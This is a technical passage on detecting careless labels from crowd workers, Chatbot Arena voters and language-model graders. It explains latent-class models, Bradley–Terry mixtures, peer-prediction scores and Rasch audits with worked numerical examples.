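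Filtering also reduced the variety of the labels. Fleisig and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives an item the same label and highest when the labels are evenly spread. Entropy generally fell as each of the three methods removed more people, most steeply with CrowdTruth. It did not generally fall when the researchers removed people at random. CrowdTruth also lowered the standard deviation of the labels in both datasets, while MACE and κ lowered it only in the survey.

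As each method removed more people, it eventually also pushed the average answer to each question further from the average among unmarked people. On the survey, this error changed little until a method had removed about 5% of people. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%, even though the creators had marked 15% and 19%. Some of those marks may be wrong, since they came from attention checks, behaviour and manual review.

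### When there is no single right label

For judgments such as harmfulness or helpfulness, filtering out workers who seem careless can distort the results more than the careless labels did. Suppose 100 people judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and 15 of them say "harmless" to everything without reading. Of the 85 who read the answer, 34 (40%) find it harmful. Counting all 100 labels lowers that share to 34%. If a filter instead removes the 15 people who disagree most with the majority, and all 15 are among the 34 who found the answer harmful, the share falls to 22%.

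Filtering out workers who often disagree with others could also remove much of one demographic group. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that MTurk workers' demographics affected how they applied labels for harmful election-related posts. Carelessness was also a problem before the study introduced strict selection criteria, with workers often ticking every label as true or every label as false.

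Disagreement also depends on the text being labeled. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured it with Gini impurity, the probability that two randomly chosen labels for a text differ. Among crowd workers, this probability was 10 percentage points higher for texts that another group of human coders had disagreed on than for texts that those coders had all labeled the same way. A worker who receives many ambiguous texts will disagree with others more often, regardless of effort.

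Checks for carelessness are safer when attentive people would hardly differ on them. Evaluators can use gold items with obvious answers, or repeat an item and see whether the person gives it the same label. Reading times also help because they don't depend on whether the person agrees with anyone. An evaluator who wants to know how opinion is distributed can then report the labels of everyone who passes, without estimating one correct label for each item.

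### How many workers use a chatbot

Some workers avoid reading by copying a chatbot's labels. Most measurements of this cover written answers, where copying leaves more traces. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers on a text summarization task used language models, but cautioned that chatbots might be less suited to other tasks.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured chatbot use in a short survey about drones in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. In a separate MTurk group that couldn't copy or paste, they estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot. In that group,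 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed a sentence.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific. Keystroke records from 928 participants between May and July 2025 showed that about 9% submitted text they had apparently not typed themselves. More people admit to having done this at some point. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said in a survey that they had used language models in some of their survey work, according to Stanford University's business school.

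Software agents that complete whole surveys by themselves seem rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that found little sign of them on most platforms. MTurk was the exception, at 16%, but the poor quality of the flagged answers suggested that they came from older scripted bots.

None of these studies measured how often people take labels from a chatbot, and the rate could be higher or lower than for writing tasks. Clicking a label takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so workers have less to gain from a chatbot. But if they have to read a long output before clicking, a chatbot could save them a lot of time.

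Crowd workers who use a chatbot for written answers may not use it for multiple-choice questions. Only 67.4% of the people Xu and Malkin flagged passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, although three current chatbots all answered it correctly. The researchers suggest that some people pasted their written answers and clicked through the rest. The people flagged by their keystrokes also gave less consistent answers on questionnaire scales, even though they outperformed others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. A model that detects random answers could catch people who click through labels this way.

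### Labels that agree too well

Workers who copy a chatbot's labels are much harder to catch. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* found that language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did, and two workers who use the same chatbot should agree even more. Their shared errors violate the assumption of conditional independence. Language-model graders cause the same problem.

Suppose five people label each item as toxic or not, and three of them copy the same chatbot. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, and so is each of the two people who read the items. MACE fits these labels best by treating the chatbot's answers as the truth, which gives the copiers a competence of 1. The two readers match the chatbot on only 68% of items, so MACE estimates their competence at 0.36, which implies that they guess on 64% of items. Removing the two workers with the lowest estimated competence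 would leave only the chatbot's labels.

Response times may not help. The people Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of 607 seconds to complete the survey, compared with 372 for the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A record of copying and pasting is more useful, though it misses workers who send a chatbot a screenshot and then click the label themselves.

Evaluators can also add an open-ended question to a labelling task. Asked in the survey for the shape of a red ball, 80.4% of suspected chatbot users called it a sphere or spherical, while 68.6% of the others said "round" or "circle". Such an answer is too weak as evidence to prove that any one person used a chatbot, and the question wouldn't catch people who use one only for the labels.

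Zhang and colleagues propose a method that uses only the labels and needs no known answers. The evaluator asks a language model to label the same items and then checks whether workers agree with each other beyond what the model's labels can explain. It extends the form of peer prediction that subtracts chance agreement. For two labels, the score for a pair of workers is

Σ_z P(z) × [P(they match on the same item | z) − P(they match on different items | z)]

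where z is the language model's label, and both items in a comparison must have the same z.

In the example above, suppose also that half the items are toxic and that the evaluator uses the same chatbot as the copiers. Among the items the chatbot labels toxic, each reader says "toxic" 68% of the time. Two readers match on 68% of these items, while their labels for different items in this group match 56% of the time, so their score is the difference, 0.12. A copier says "toxic" to every item in the group, so a copier and a reader match equally often on the same item and on different ones, and their score is 0.

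| Pair of workers | Score without the chatbot's labels | Score with them |
|---|---|---|
| Two who read the items | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One reader and one copier | 0.18 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Real chatbots don't always repeat their answers, so workers who copy from them won't score exactly zero. When Zhang and colleagues had five language models label items several times, two sets of labels from the same model remained correlated after the researchers accounted for a third set. But people's labels were more strongly related to each other than to the model's, which is all the method requires to catch workers who copy without reading.

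The researchers tested the method on two sets of human labels. In one, MTurk workers had judged 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In the other, Prolific workers had graded AI outputs by comparing 10,461 pairs of language model answers. The researchers replaced up to 20% of the workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, up to 20% with ones who clicked at random, and up to 20% with ones who nearly always gave the most common label.

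The table shows the average AUC, the probability that a real worker gets a better score than a simulated cheater. Chance gives 0.5. The figures in brackets are the 10th percentiles across runs.

| Labels | Dawid–Skene | Agreement beyond chance | The same, given GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensiveness | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
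| Toxicity | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The new method helped most with the comparisons of AI answers. In the worst runs on these comparisons, Dawid–Skene rated the cheaters above the real workers more often than not. Dawid–Skene still worked well when few workers copied a chatbot or when each copier used a different one, because the copiers' labels then stood out. It often did better than the new method when all the cheaters clicked at random or favoured one label.

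These tests favour the new method, because the evaluator used the same model as the cheaters. If the evaluator doesn't know which chatbot workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score with several candidates and keeping the lowest. In most cases, the evaluator could label only half the items and the method still beat the version without a chatbot. The tests also used models that are now old and treated every original worker as honest, though some may have been careless. As language models come to judge more like people, the method will have less distinctly human agreement to detect.

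The method can also misjudge an attentive person. Someone who reads every item and independently reaches the same conclusions as the chatbot would score close to zero, just like a worker who copied its answers.

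## Voters who compare chatbot answers

Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, picks two models and shows a visitor their answers to compare. The visitor can vote for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. Nobody hires or trains these voters. Many come for free access to the models, and they face no penalty for voting carelessly.

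Crowd workers usually label the same items, so an analyst can compare their labels using MACE or Dawid–Skene. But Arena visitors write their own prompts, so there is usually only one vote on any pair of answers. Different votes still involve the same models, and the leaderboard combines all the votes to estimate each model's strength.

### How votes become ratings

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that a voter prefers its answer to model j's depends only on the difference between their strengths:

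P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The operator chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through their common opponents. To get rating points, *JudgeArena* (2026) multiplies the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174. A lead of 400 points then means odds of ten to one.

### Adding a careless class

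Suppose voter v ignores the answers and picks a side at random in a share εᵥ of votes. The formula becomes

P(i beats j) = (1 − εᵥ) σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + εᵥ / 2

This is the two-class mixture again, with the hidden class attached to the single vote. If a model truly wins 75% of its comparisons with another and a fifth of the votes are random, it wins 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. An operator who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model will see a lead of 147 points instead of 191. Larger gaps shrink by a larger proportion:

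| True win rate | True lead in points | Win rate with 20% random votes | Apparent lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 54% | 28 |
| 75% | 191 | 70% | 147 |
| 90% | 382 | 82% | 263 |
| 99% | 798 | 89% | 367 |

Even a perfect model would win only 90% of these votes, so no lead could appear larger than 382 points.

Because the shrinkage is uneven, the observed win rates no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A truly beats B 75% of the time, and B beats C equally often. If a fifth of the votes are random, both figures fall to 70%, and the model then predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time. The actual figure would be 82%. An analyst could in principle estimate the share of random votes from such discrepancies, but chatbots' win rates can also depart from Bradley–Terry for other reasons, such as one chatbot being good at code and another at poetry.

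### Always left, or always a tie

If a voter picks the left answer whenever they don't read, the last term is no longer εᵥ/2. It is εᵥ when model i is on the left and zero when it is on the right. If the site assigns sides at random, the term still averages εᵥ/2, and the gaps shrink as before.

Voters who always pick the left answer are easier to catch than random clickers, because the analyst doesn't need to know which answers were better. An attentive voter who never declares a tie should pick the left answer about half the time. If 5% of voters always pick left, a voter who picks left ten times in a row has a 98% probability of being one of them, compared with 46% after four in a row.

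In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported a bias towards the left answer in votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons. Arena added a term to its Bradley–Terry model to correct the ratings for it, but the term doesn't identify which voters cause the bias. It could come from a few people who always pick left or from many who lean slightly that way. If a few people always pick left, a constant bonus for the left side wouldn't fit the votes exactly. With 5% of voters doing so, the left side's advantage would be about 17 rating points between equal models, but 42 when one model truly wins 90% of the time.

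Ties require a model with three outcomes. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an extension that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. In it, model i wins with probability σ(θᵢ − θⱼ − c), model j wins with probability σ(θⱼ − θᵢ − c), and otherwise they tie. A larger c means more ties. To model a voter who declares a tie whenever they don't read the answers, the analyst multiplies all three probabilities by 1 − εᵥ and adds εᵥ to the probability of a tie.

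Chatbot Arena has used a simpler method. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it counts a tie as half a win for each side, and that its operators have also suggested dropping ties. If a model wins 60% of votes, loses 20% and ties 20%, counting ties as half-wins gives it a 70% win rate and a lead of 147 points, while dropping them gives 75% and 191 points. Dropping ties is right if they all came from people who didn't read the answers, but if the ties were sincere, it discards evidence that the answers were about equally good.

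### When careless votes change the order

If random votes are spread evenly across all comparisons, every win rate moves towards 50% but stays on the same side of it. With enough votes, the ranking of the models stays the same.

As with scores, the order of the models can change if the careless votes fall mostly on some of them. Suppose A beats a common opponent 75% of the time and B beats it 72% of the time, which puts A 27 rating points ahead. If a fifth of A's votes are random and none of B's are, A's win rate drops to 70% and B leads by 17 points. Random votes help a weak model, since the same share of them would raise a 25% win rate to 30%.

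A newly released model might attract unusually many curious visitors who don't read closely, though there is no direct evidence of this. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says new and leading models may appear more often and that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased. Reweighting corrects for how often models are paired, but not for how carefully people vote on them.

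Chance can also reorder models that have few votes. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the two models that moved five places when 10% of votes were replaced went in opposite directions, one from 39th to 34th and the other from 36th to 41st. When only 5% were replaced, the first model fell to 41st. These shifts look more like chance than a steady effect of carelessness. The three models in the experiment together appeared in less than 10% of about 55,000 comparisons, so each had few votes.

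Huang and colleagues looked for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking, removed them and recalculated the ratings. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In both votes, the model originally ranked second had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th.

| Leaderboard | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
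| Vision Arena (images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench's ranking may have been sturdier because it used 80 carefully designed questions and expert graders, and compared only six models. These results are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change a ranking. There is also no proof that the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were careless. A language model judged them atypical, but the voters may have meant them.

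Upsets like these have so much influence because less expected results move the estimates more in a Bradley–Terry fit. If a model should win 97% of the time, a loss pulls on the estimated gap with a strength of 0.97, and a win with a strength of 0.03. Adding a careless class to the model weakens the pull of an upset. If a fifth of votes are random, the upset has an 81% probability of being careless, and its pull falls to about 0.19.

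### Apathetic and arbitrary votes

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bad vote. Apathetic votes come from people with no reason to take care, adversarial votes from people promoting a particular model, and arbitrary votes from people who try their best to choose between answers that are hard to rank. Only apathetic votes count as careless in this report.

The mixture model can't separate apathetic from arbitrary votes when the two chatbots are equally good. Attentive voters and random clickers then each have a 50% chance of choosing either chatbot, so a 20% prior probability that a voter is careless stays at 20% after any vote. If the stronger chatbot wins 75% of attentive votes, a vote for the weaker one raises the probability of carelessness from 20% to 33%, and a vote for the stronger one lowers it to 14%.

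To see how much careful people disagree, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who were interested in the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students judged four language models' answers to open-ended prompts such as "How can the education system be improved?" They rated aspects such as reasoning and writing style separately, which should be easier than giving an overall vote. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance as Cohen's κ does, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

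Filtering voters by agreement would therefore remove careful ones here too. The Bradley–Terry model makes this worse by assuming that the stronger chatbot is equally likely to win on every prompt. Someone who mostly asks for poems or opinions will vote for the weaker chatbot more often than someone who asks for working code, and so will look more careless.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other users' rankings, because people tend to agree more about models than about individual answers. They also argue that arbitrary votes are useful, since they show that two models do about equally well on many real requests.

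### What Arena filters

In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It describes these votes as "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses". Zhao and colleagues call such votes apathetic. The changelog entry doesn't specify which test Arena uses or how many votes it removes. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings hardly changed.

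An earlier test is public. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for questions about scientific literature, gives the formula it took from Chatbot Arena. For each vote, the test calculates the share of past votes on the same pair of models that were at least as high as the new one:

pᵢ = (number of past votes at least as high + 1) / (number of past votes + 1)

It then adds up −2 ln pᵢ over the user's votes. If the total exceeds a threshold from the chi-square distribution at any of five randomly chosen points, the test flags the user.

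*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 25 users with repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, the method caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user, giving a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 96%. The paper reports a true positive rate of about 90%, but this is the share of flagged users who were anomalous. The method missed people who behaved oddly only some of the time.

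The test is also poor at detecting random clicking. Suppose that in every pair, a quarter of past voters preferred the weaker model, and a vote for the weaker model is coded as the higher value. Each such vote adds 2.77 to the total, and each vote for the stronger model adds almost nothing. A random clicker's total then grows by about 1.4 per vote while the threshold grows by about 2, so the test would practically never flag them. Someone who always preferred the weaker model would be flagged only after about 35 votes.

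Comparing new votes with old ones also assumes that attentive voters don't change how they vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on 14 often-judged pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters also became harsher over time. A filter with an old baseline could therefore flag votes as anomalous because voters' standards had risen.

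### Estimating how reliable each voter is

CrowdBT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, estimates the strengths of the items and the reliability of the voters together. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes its reliability parameter ηᵥ, which runs from 0 to 1. The probability of a vote for i is

P(i beats j) = ηᵥ σ(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (1 − ηᵥ) σ(θⱼ − θᵢ)

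Here the voter follows the Bradley–Terry model with probability ηᵥ and otherwise reverses it. This formula is identical to the careless one when ηᵥ = 1 − εᵥ/2. A voter who clicks at random a fifth of the time has an ηᵥ of 0.9, and one who always clicks at random has an ηᵥ of 0.5. A voter with an ηᵥ below 0.5 tends to vote for the weaker model, perhaps because they misread the buttons.

With few comparisons, an item that has won every time could get an infinite strength estimate. CrowdBT prevents this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real one, according to a perfectly reliable imaginary voter.

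Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, give each voter an ability aᵥ that multiplies the difference in strength:

P(i beats j) = σ(aᵥ(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A voter with low ability reads the answers but has trouble telling them apart. Suppose two voters both choose the stronger model 70% of the time when a typical voter does so 75% of the time. One has low ability, and the other clicks at random on a fifth of votes. When a typical voter chooses the stronger model 99% of the time, the voter with low ability does so 97% of the time and the voter who sometimes clicks at random only 89%. Obvious comparisons therefore separate weak judgement from carelessness better than close ones.

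Liu and colleagues tested their model on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023. The votes came from 13,000 network addresses, but only 42 addresses met the minimum of 50 votes. Including each voter's ability improved the model's predictions of votes slightly, raising the AUC from 0.750 to 0.758. The researchers then altered some voters' records, for example by reversing every vote or turning them all into ties. The model identified these voters with an F1 score of about 90%, or up to 95% with a slightly higher cutoff.

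The researchers' simulated "random" voters were easier to catch than real ones would be. They changed each win into a tie or a loss, so the simulated votes never matched the original choice and tended to favour the weaker model. A person who really clicks at random has an ability of zero, and their estimated ability is about as likely to fall above zero as below it, so a cutoff at zero would miss about half of such people.

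### Too few votes per person

Most voters cast far too few votes for any of these latent-class models to be useful. Chen and colleagues counted 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, an average of fewer than four each. The identifiers come from network addresses, so everyone in an office may share one, and one person may have several.

Suppose 20% of voters click at random every time, while the rest choose the stronger model in 75% of comparisons. An analyst who knows which model is stronger flags anyone with a probability of carelessness above 0.5:

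| Votes cast | Random clickers flagged | Attentive voters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 31% | 5% |
| 10 | 62% | 8% |
| 50 | 94% | 1% |

After two votes, the probability that someone is a random clicker reaches 0.5, and no higher, only if they picked the weaker model both times. With four votes, about two in five flags would be wrong. Real comparisons are also closer than this. Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model won about 67% of the votes for one answer or the other when the models were at least 20 points apart. If it won at that rate in every comparison, only 76% of random clickers would be caught even with 50 votes each.

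Requiring 50 votes would exclude most voters. Liu and colleagues instead set people aside until they have voted often enough, but most visitors may never do so.

An analyst can pool voters and estimate what share of a group's votes are careless without classifying any individual. If attentive people would choose the stronger model 75% of the time and a group does so 70% of the time, a fifth of the group's votes are random. With 1,000 people casting two votes each, the margin of error on that share is about 8 percentage points either way. The analyst could group votes by how people reached the site, how quickly they voted or how far into a session they were. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes numbering the votes within each continuous conversation, which would let the analyst check whether attention fades.

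Pooling still requires knowing how attentive people would vote, and a group that asks more subjective questions will also look more random. Pooling works better for tracking changes. Chen and colleagues point out that falling attention would push the stronger model's share towards 50%, and they found no trend from January to August 2024. But their margin of error was ±1.9 percentage points, and an extra 10% of random votes would lower the share by only about 1.7 points, so they could have missed a moderate rise in carelessness.

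If a pair is repeated with the sides swapped, a person who always picks left will contradict their earlier vote every time. A random clicker is harder to detect because they would contradict it only half the time, as would an attentive person who found the answers equally good. Showing the pair to several other visitors would help identify such close cases.

A comparison with a known answer reveals more about whether a voter is careless than an ordinary vote does. If attentive voters get it right 98% of the time and careless voters click at random, one wrong vote raises the probability that a voter is careless from 20% to 86%, and one right vote lowers it to 11%. The site could create such comparisons from visitors' own prompts by occasionally including a deliberately broken model, as Ji and colleagues did with paid workers. But half of the random clickers would pass, and a visitor whose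 only vote was on such a comparison would contribute nothing to the ratings of real models.

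## Language models as graders

A language model can grade many answers without getting tired or skipping pages to save time, but its grades may still be unrelated to the answers' content. A practical definition of a careless grade from a model is one that would have been the same if the relevant content had been different.

In the extreme case, the scores barely depend on the output being graded. A model may also give nearly everything the same score, such as 4 out of 5. If the rubric has five criteria, the model might base all five scores on one overall impression, or one criterion might have no effect on its scores. In a long output, a serious error might lower the grade if it is on the first page but not if it is on the last.

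Severity doesn't count as carelessness here either. Position bias, a preference for the first or the second answer in a comparison because of its position, is careless only when it overrides the content. If a clearly better answer wins in either position, the grade still depends on the answers. Swapping the answers reveals a model that always picks the first one, just as it reveals the Arena voter who always picks left.

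Grades can also vary at random between runs, partly because of the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. A model might give the same answer a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next, but its average over many runs could still follow quality closely. A model that gives every answer a 4 doesn't vary between runs, even though its grades don't depend on quality.

### The model, its prompt or a single grade

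For a human grader, the hidden class describes either the person or an individual grade. A language model's behaviour also depends on its version, prompt and settings, so a model that grades well in one evaluation can be useless in another.

In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) asked seven models whether AI answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer. On a set of 100 hard items, every model accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones when the prompt included the reference answer. Without it, all seven accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. Only about 24 of the answers were correct, so these rates are imprecise. Models without the reference answer had to solve the problems themselves, so their failure probably reflects a lack of ability rather than inattention.

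A new model version can also change the grades. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An analyst testing whether a grader persistently ignores content should therefore treat each combination of model version, prompt and settings as a separate grader.

If the cause of careless grading lies in the output being graded, the latent class should be assigned to each judgment. For example, the same model might grade short answers properly but miss the ends of long ones. Running the model again on the same output may not help, because the cause is still there, so all the runs may share the same latent class.

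### Why ten runs can be worth fewer than two

Zhang and Martinez measured how much repeated runs resemble each other and built a latent-class model that allows for it. As in Dawid–Skene, the hidden class belongs to the item, which is either correct or wrong, and not to the grader. Let θ be the share of answers that are correct, ε₀ the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer, and ε₁ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If N runs on the same item were independent, the number of acceptances k would follow a mixture of two binomial distributions:

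k ~ (1 − θ) Bin(N, ε₀) + θ Bin(N, 1 − ε₁)

This mixture can reveal the error rates without any known answers. If ε₀ is 20% and ε₁ is 10%, the counts from ten runs cluster around 2 for wrong answers and 9 for correct ones. The positions of the clusters give the error rates, and their sizes give θ. The method requires at least three runs per item and the assumption that the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The assumption is needed because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" would fit the counts equally well.

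Real runs aren't independent, because each one starts from the same text. The model may reject a correct answer nearly every time if it is in an unusual algebraic form, but accept another correct answer nearly every time. The counts pile up at 0 and 10 instead of around 2 and 9. The binomial mixture can fit this pattern only with both error rates near zero, so it counts consistent mistakes as correct verdicts.

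The beta-binomial model gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of ε₀ for wrong answers and 1 − ε₁ for correct ones:

k ~ (1 − θ) BetaBin(N, ε₀s, (1 − ε₀)s) + θ BetaBin(N, (1 − ε₁)s, ε₁s), where s = (1 − ρ)/ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item, among items of the same class. The model becomes the binomial mixture when ρ is 0, and the runs almost always match when ρ is near 1. N runs contain as much information as N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones.

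Suppose half the answers are correct, and the error rates are again 20% and 10%. An answer accepted once has an 82% probability of being correct. If the runs were independent, ten acceptances out of ten would raise the odds to more than three million to one. With ρ at 0.7, ten acceptances raise the probability to only 91%.

Estimating ρ as well takes more data. Zhang and Martinez prove that five runs per item are enough for almost all values of the parameters, but with four, two different solutions can fit the data equally well. If ρ is exactly 1, no number of runs is enough, because all runs on an item give the same verdict.

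### What the repeated runs showed

The researchers used 250 items with human labels, 150 of them from an easier set in which about half the answers were correct. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for 52,500 judgments in total. On the easier set, the correlation between runs (ρ) ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten runs gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs.

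In all 42 combinations of seven models, three prompts and two sets of items, the binomial mixture's 95% interval for ε₀ did not contain the value based on human labels. The mixture also underestimated the total error rate, ε₀ + ε₁, every time, typically by 31 percentage points.

The beta-binomial model's intervals for ε₀ contained the human-based value in 19 of 21 combinations on the easier set and 12 of 21 on the harder one. Most of the failures came from the prompt without a reference answer, where the language models violated the assumption that graders accept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The intervals on the easier set averaged 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the binomial mixture. The correction therefore mostly widens the intervals to reflect how little information the repeated runs provide. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and ρ at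 0.9, even the beta-binomial model underestimated the error by about 19 points with ten runs.

How well the model separated correct from wrong answers depended on the gap between the rates at which the grader accepted each, (1 − ε₁) − ε₀. The square of this gap is the spammer score used for crowd workers. In the table, the AUC is the probability that the model rates a correct answer as more likely to be correct than a wrong one.

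| Gap between acceptance rates | Combinations | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 |

The grades from the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, depended least on the content of the answers. On the easier set, with the reference answer in the prompt, it accepted 88% of correct answers and 79% of wrong ones, which gives a spammer score below 0.01. Yet its runs agreed with each other more than any other model's under that prompt (ρ = 0.89), so ranking the graders by consistency would have put it first.

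A small gap between a model's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers doesn't show whether the model ignores the answers or can't judge them. Very easy items could help distinguish the two. A weak but responsive grader should reject "Paris" when the reference answer is "7", while one that ignores the answers would accept it about as often as a correct answer.

Known answers are more useful for estimating θ than for classifying individual items. Among combinations with a positive gap, revealing the labels of 10% of items reduced the average error in θ from 12 percentage points to 3, but didn't improve the ranking of the unlabelled items. The improvement in θ is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that correct answers were properly represented, which a random sample wouldn't guarantee.

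### Severity in three Rasch audits

Three studies from 2026 use Rasch models, which educational researchers developed to separate the quality of a piece of work from the severity of whoever graded it. For item n, criterion i, grader j and score k, the model is

ln [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

Now θₙ is the quality of the item, δᵢ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, αⱼ is the grader's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to score k. The equation assumes that all graders respond equally strongly to quality, so it has no term for differences in that response. The only possible sign that a grader ignores content is therefore a poor fit between its scores and the model.

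Sunkavalli's study covered 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English school essays. Twelve models from four companies each scored the Portuguese essays three times, and eleven of them did the same with the English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

The twelve models' average scores on the Portuguese essays ranged from 189 points below the human average to 30 above it, a spread of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. But their correlations with the human scores were similar, between .47 and .56. On the English essays, the models' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human raters differed by about 1%. Differences in severity accounted for 17% of the total variance in the Portuguese scores, and differences between runs accounted for 8%.

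Subtracting each model's average offset partly corrects this kind of severity. With 100 human-scored essays as a reference, it reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. At a pass mark of 600, one severe model had failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. The correction reduced this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that had failing human scores. This correction can't repair a grader that ignores content, because shifting its scores adds no information about the essays.

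The audit also tested whether the models' severity changed with essay quality. The models scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Drifting towards a default score would produce this pattern, but so would errors in the human scores, since an essay with a very low score has often been marked too low by chance. Sunkavalli therefore used one human rater's scores to sort the English essays by quality and the other's to measure the models' severity. The pattern remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last.

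Another analysis dealt with halo, in which one overall impression influences the scores for separate criteria. Asking about each criterion in a separate call lowered the median remaining correlation between criteria from .31 to .16 across six cheaper models. This may be an inexpensive way to reduce the skipping of rubric points. People show halo too. When Sunkavalli compared models and trained people on the same two sets of essays, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters.

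In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied the same kind of model to hate speech. Nine language models answered ten questions about each of up to 5,990 social media comments, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. All nine detected signs of hatred more readily than the median human rater did.

They then reversed the order of the questions for a set of 70 comments. This significantly changed the severity of four models, all of which became less likely to report hatred. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up one step on an answer scale fell by nearly half. These four models' answers therefore depended partly on the order of the questions.

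The study also shows that agreement doesn't prove the grading is sound. The models' ratings on the violence question agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .758, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the steps on that question's answer scale were in the wrong order, so at least one of the middle options was never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment.

Those two studies concern human writing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines graders of AI outputs. Seventeen small open-weight models and eight people rated 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted separate Rasch models to the two groups' ratings. The resulting estimates of summary quality had a correlation of .37 between the groups, which rose to .69 when only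 the three human experts and the seven largest models were compared.

Cong and colleagues also measured how far each summary's ratings on each quality were from the Rasch model's predictions. These residuals were almost uncorrelated between people and language models, with a correlation of .09 in both comparisons. On consistency, the language models had large residuals in 75% of cases, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% for the language models and 57% for people.

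Judging consistency requires checking the summary's claims against the article, so a grader would do badly if it ignored the article, or if it used the article but had trouble checking the facts. No article was longer than 540 words, so the study provides little evidence about whether graders miss parts of long texts.

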